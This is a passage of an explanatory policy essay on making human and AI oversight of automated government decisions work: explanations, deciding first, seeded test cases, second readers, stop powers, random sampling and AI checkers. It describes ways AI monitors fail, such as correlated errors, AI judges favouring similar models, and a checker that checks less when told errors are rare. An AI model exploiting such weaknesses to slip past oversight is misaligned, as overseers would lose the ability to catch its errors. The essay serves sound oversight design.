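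### Explaining the output

A language model can easily write an explanation for every output, but recent trials have found small benefits at best. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 points for another, but people did not become measurably better at telling right advice from wrong.

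A gain like this can come from people following a good tool more often. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it whether or not it is right. They will then make the right choice 3 points more often but catch fewer of the tool's mistakes.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, largely when the predictions were wrong, and did not make decisions more accurate. Expertise gave only partial protection in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested tutors and paid online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without reasons, the tutors chose wrongly 66% of the time and the online participants 76%. When it added written reasons, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

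Redesigning the display may not help much either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed an AI agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an earlier finding, from five studies with 731 participants, that explanations help only when they are easy to check. An agency should therefore prefer a short reason with a date and page number to a fluent paragraph.

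Officials should also be able to correct the system easily. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The UK Home Office and the Polish job centres both required an explanation from staff who disagreed with the system but not from those who agreed. Treating both groups the same would be a sensible and inexpensive start.

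### Deciding before seeing the output

Some measures require officials to record their own decision before they see the system's output, so they have to reach it without the system's help. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. According to *AI Watchdog*, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. However, in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three of these measures failed, particularly among participants who least enjoyed effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several versions among people writing with AI, using planted errors to measure over-reliance, and found significant differences between only some of the groups.

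People who decide first may also keep a wrong answer after seeing the right one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of questions right by themselves and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also read its explanation, they got 48.8% right. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could probably have done much better by always adopting its answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against automation bias may lead overseers to discount good advice, and that the law may even encourage developers to design for this.

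Deciding every case first would also use up most of the time the system was supposed to save. An agency could instead require this for a random 5% of cases. The official from the previous section who approves 120 outputs a day would decide six cases a day unaided. This would keep her in practice, which matters if *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is right that overseeing wears down the skills it needs. It would also show the agency how often she and the system disagree when they decide independently.

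### Seeded cases at airports

Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threats for 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation authority was about to introduce software that adds images of guns and other threats to X-rays of passengers' bags. When screeners spot a threat, they press a button and the software immediately shows whether it was a test. Many airports now add fake threats to 1% to 4% of bag images, and the European Union requires extra training for screeners who miss too many of them.

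*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. It compared the screeners' scores on these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the tests. The odds of catching it rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in a screener's score on the planted images. If one screener had a 79% chance of catching an item, another who scored one standard deviation higher would have about an 85% chance.

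So seeded cases can measure vigilance during real work, which few other methods can do. The study did not test whether they also improve vigilance. They should reduce the prevalence effect somewhat, since screeners see threats more often, and they give screeners feedback that real work seldom provides.

Scoring a screener fairly takes many planted images. With about 100 images per screener, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance, which is good enough for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences for the individual, that share should be at least 80%, which took 214 images on average.

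If seeded cases made up 3% of her workload, the official with 120 outputs a day would see 100 of them in about 28 working days. A colleague who decides ten complicated files a day would need well over a year, so the agency could measure performance only for that colleague's team as a whole.

#### How seeding goes wrong

Seeded cases lose their value when staff can recognise them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. About 34% contained visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it added the threat to a bag. A screener who learns to look for the flaws will score well and may still miss real bombs. Similarly, a benefits official might learn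 to recognise test claimants because they never have a telephone number.

Screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues scored higher on planted images than in covert tests, so an agency shouldn't assume that reviewers who catch 90% of planted errors will catch 90% of real ones. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the same threats before.

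The type of error planted also matters. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes visible failures from silent ones, which people find only if they look for them. In a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), participants felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. An agency should therefore plant some wrongful refusals that look entirely normal, and it must also make sure that no fictional claimant gets paid.

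Even good seeded cases only test for errors that somebody has thought of. If the people who wrote the cases had misunderstood the law in the same way as everyone else, the cases would not have revealed the missing discretion in Australia's compliance framework.

### A second reader

Suppose an agency pays two officials to check the same files, and each misses 30% of errors. If they work independently, only 9% of errors get past both. But if the second official trusts the first and studies only half the files, 19.5% get through.

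*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong prompt or to miss a problem that the automation didn't flag. Training on automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. A second official who reviews a case on the same screen may therefore add very little, and should work without seeing the first official's decision.

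Using a second reader selectively has had a much more encouraging result in medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with nearly 106,000 women. For half of them, image-recognition software rated each examination's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most examinations, and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women this way, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and did 44% fewer readings.

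The trial is strong evidence that software can direct human attention well when it has a narrow task and researchers can check its results against biopsies. But a radiologist still looked at every woman's images and could catch what the software failed to flag. A benefits agency whose staff read only the high-risk files would lose that protection.

### A power to stop the system

Officials can protect everyone a fault would affect by stopping the system, rather than correcting one case at a time with overrides. Toyota's factory workers can halt the production line, and in 2002 Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital, adopted a similar policy that lets any employee stop a process that might harm a patient.

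How well this would work in a benefits office depends on how much one official can see. Suppose a faulty rule spoils 1 output in 1,000. An official who approves 26,400 outputs a year would see about 26 spoiled ones, or one every eight working days, and each may look like an isolated mistake. Together, 100 such officials would see 12 a day. The agency would therefore do better to count the reports about each rule and automatically pause a rule when, say, five officials have reported it within a week.

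Pausing a faulty system makes sense only if the pause does less harm than the fault. When Natalie James paused benefit cancellations in Australia, people kept their money. If the aged care department paused its funding algorithm without staff ready to decide by hand, older people would wait longer for care. Somebody also has to check that the pause has taken effect, since DEWR's software cancelled 45 payments after the order to stop.

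AI agents need more frequent stopping points because they can take many actions between checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. This limits the damage an agent can do before someone checks its work, but that person still has to notice the damage.

### How many cases the head of an agency has to check

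An agency head can't read every case, but her staff can examine a random sample from scratch. If the AI gets a share *q* of cases wrong, the chance that *n* random cases include no error is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls to about 5% when *q* × *n* reaches 3. So if 1 case in 1,000 is wrong, her staff need to sample about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one error.

If an official's staff find no errors in *n* cases, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would nearly always have produced at least one error. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses this rule to work out when AI drafts no longer need checking.

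| Random cases checked | Chance of meeting an error if 1 in 1,000 is wrong | If none turns up, the error rate is below about |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

Officials can easily overrate a sample in which they find no errors, because many wrong results could remain among the cases they didn't check. Australia's aged care department completes more than 200,000 assessments a year, so a sample of 300 with no errors found would still leave room for about 2,000 wrong results, and a sample of 3,000 would leave room for 200. Staff must also be able to recognise errors. If they miss 30% of them, they need to check about 4,300 cases to get the same assurance as 3,000 would give if they missed none. At half an hour each, 3,000 cases take 1,500 hours, or most of one official's working year, which is a modest amount of staff time for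 an agency of that size.

An official can find some errors by checking far fewer cases if she knows where to look. Suppose that 1 refusal in 1,000 is wrong, and that all the wrong ones concern women returning from maternity leave, who account for 2% of refusals. The error rate in that group is 5%, so checking about 60 of their cases would be enough. This only works if she already suspects that group, so she still needs the general sample to find errors that nobody suspects.

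### Cases missing from the list

The official's staff will probably draw the sample from the system's own list of cases. If the system closes some applications without recording them, those applications cannot be in the sample, however large it is. If the staff checked three thousand cases and found no errors, she could conclude that nearly all the listed decisions are correct, but she would learn nothing about applicants missing from the list.

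To learn about cases missing from the system's reports, an official needs an independent source. Suppose welfare charities give her staff the names of 200 people whose applications the agency certainly received, and 180 of them appear in the reports. The other 20 (10%) are missing, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. If the reports list 9,000 cases in all, the true total is probably around 10,000, with roughly 630 to 1,580 cases missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in the next catch.

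The estimate assumes that the 200 people are typical and that neither the system nor its operator can tell who they are. The charities may have helped their clients with the forms, which would make their applications easier to record. If these clients were half as likely to go missing as other people, the share missing among everyone else would be 20%. A contractor that obtained the names could also make sure that all 200 appeared. Errors in matching would instead make the estimate too high. If five of the 20 seem missing only because somebody misspelt their names, the true figure is 7.5%.

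If all 200 had appeared, the rule from the previous calculation would apply again, and up to 1.5% of cases could still be missing.

### A second AI as checker

Another AI system used as a checker can read every case, which no official can, and it costs very little. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best caught 71, at about four cents per error, and the worst caught 30. All eleven together caught 93. Because the systems differed so much, an agency should test a checker on cases with planted errors before relying on it. The test should also include cases without planted errors, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did, to see how often the checker raises false alarms.

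In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where he had deleted information instead of changing it. A second AI may therefore fail to tell a senior official what a briefing leaves out.

#### Errors that checkers share

If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. But some errors are hard for every system, so using many checkers helps less than it would if their misses were independent. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

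Larger studies suggest the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did the most accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves. Buying the checking model from a different supplier therefore helps, but less than an agency might expect.

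Shared data is a more serious problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the checker catches 70% of the errors that don't come from records both systems rely on. If none of the errors come from shared records, 30 remain. If half do, such as when parental leave is entered as unemployment, the checker misses all of those, and 65 remain. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of correct outputs, officials have to sort 35 real errors from 495 false alarms, and may soon stop looking carefully.

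Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors, but nobody checked how many of the other comments were justified. The study was also small, and Litvak, who ran it alone, checked only some of the results by hand.

A checker can also become less thorough when told that errors are rare. Lijo had one AI model check the figures in another model's draft briefs against company filings. When he told the checking model that drafts contained errors one-tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. A contractor could therefore weaken the check on its own product by understating its error rate.

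A second AI may work best alongside random sampling. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food benefits in which AI flags specific problems for staff to check. It assumes that AI can detect only some kinds of error, such as data-entry errors, and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they review. Under these assumptions, even if the AI flagged every error it could detect, about a fifth of those errors would remain after review, along with all errors of other kinds. Staff could find some of these other errors by also reviewing a random sample of cases.

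### Audits, complaints and reports from staff

The best trial of routine audits was conducted on village road projects in Indonesia. In the experiment, described in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken raised the chance of a government audit from about 4% to 100% for randomly chosen projects. This reduced missing spending, measured against engineers' independent estimates of what each road should have cost, by about eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects had little effect on average. The prospect of an audit might also improve the conduct of the contractors and managers responsible for an AI system, though it wouldn't by itself change how the software behaves.

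Audits do little if the audited organisation can avoid them. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but largely lets employers decide whether the law covers their tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Audits can also be too narrow, like Deloitte's review of the compliance framework.

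Caputo proposes that US courts defer to agencies that audit their AI against set standards. Each system would have a dossier recording its purpose, tests and versions, and an update that in effect changed the rule the system applied would require a new legal process. He expects this to be less burdensome than it seems, because one evaluation of a system can support many decisions.

Tracking complaints costs less than auditing decisions, but the results are harder to interpret. Suppose two offices each wrongly refuse 100 people. If 20 complain in the first office and only 5 in the second because fewer know how, the first looks four times worse despite making the same number of errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also measuring whether people can use the complaints procedure, how long it takes, how often it changes the result and whether the same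 problem returns.

Front-line staff may notice a fault before any claimant complains, but reporting it can be risky. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee claimed to have lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. American pilots have better protection. Since 1976 they have sent reports of safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names from the reports.

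Officials who report faults need an independent recipient as much as they need protection. Colleen Taylor's complaint about Robodebt ended up with the managers who ran the scheme. Reports of faults in AI systems would need to go to someone outside the programme who is obliged to answer them.

### Making the agency justify the system first

Green thinks policymakers should stop relying on human oversight to make a doubtful system acceptable. He would instead require agencies to publish a justification and win public approval before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions.

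In its justification, the agency must first show that the decision should involve an algorithm at all. Some uses, such as predictive policing, might be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would weigh how much discretion the decision needs against how well the algorithm has performed in open and rigorous tests. If the agency also wants people to oversee the algorithm, it must show by experiment that they can. It would first test members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, and then the staff who would do the job. After launch, it would continue monitoring, including for racial disparities in overrides.

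As an example of approval, he cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology. National agencies could invite and answer public comments, as they do for new regulations. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly urges American states to ask whether to use AI at all before asking how.

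Green's proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. It would also have forced the Robodebt departments to publish their method while lawyers still doubted that it was legal. But the evidence for the proposal is mainly that current policies fail, not that his process leads to better systems. Public approval also doesn't guarantee fairness, since the Dutch parliament shared the blame for the harsh childcare benefit rules.

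Approval before launch would not have prevented the unlawful cancellations in Australia's compliance framework, because the law changed after the software was running. Caputo's rule about updates would not have prevented them either, because nobody had updated the software. An agency needs to repeat the review whenever the law or the system changes.

### What checking costs, and when overrides do harm

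These measures can be slow and expensive. Revising the American air quality standard, including public comments, took three years, and claimants may suffer while a better system waits for approval. Agencies also can't easily predict from a system's accuracy how much of its work people will need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For an agency with 200,000 cases a year, that is a difference of about 19,000 reviews.

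Lijo offers a way to judge when checking is worth the time. In his model, it stops paying when the error rate falls below

time to find an error ÷ (cost of an uncorrected error − cost of correcting it)

If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, correcting it takes 10, and leaving it uncorrected takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. By the rule for clean samples, the agency would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below this threshold.

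The result depends heavily on whose time is counted. Suppose only 60 of the 600 minutes fall on the agency and the rest on the claimant. An agency that ignores the claimant's share would calculate 5/50 and stop checking when 10% of outputs were still wrong. The complaint that oversight takes too much time is therefore much stronger from the agency's point of view than from the claimant's.

The other objection is that officials can make good outputs worse, as most judges in the American bail study did when they overrode the algorithm. Evidence from the Allegheny screeners suggests that other officials use overrides well. An agency should therefore check samples of both overrides and approvals, and limit overrides where they consistently do harm.

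Green accepts part of this objection. Where a decision needs little discretion and an algorithm has proved reliable, he would rely mostly on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. A pension calculated from a birth date and a contribution record might qualify. Reviewers could then check random samples, missing cases and appeals instead of approving every calculation.
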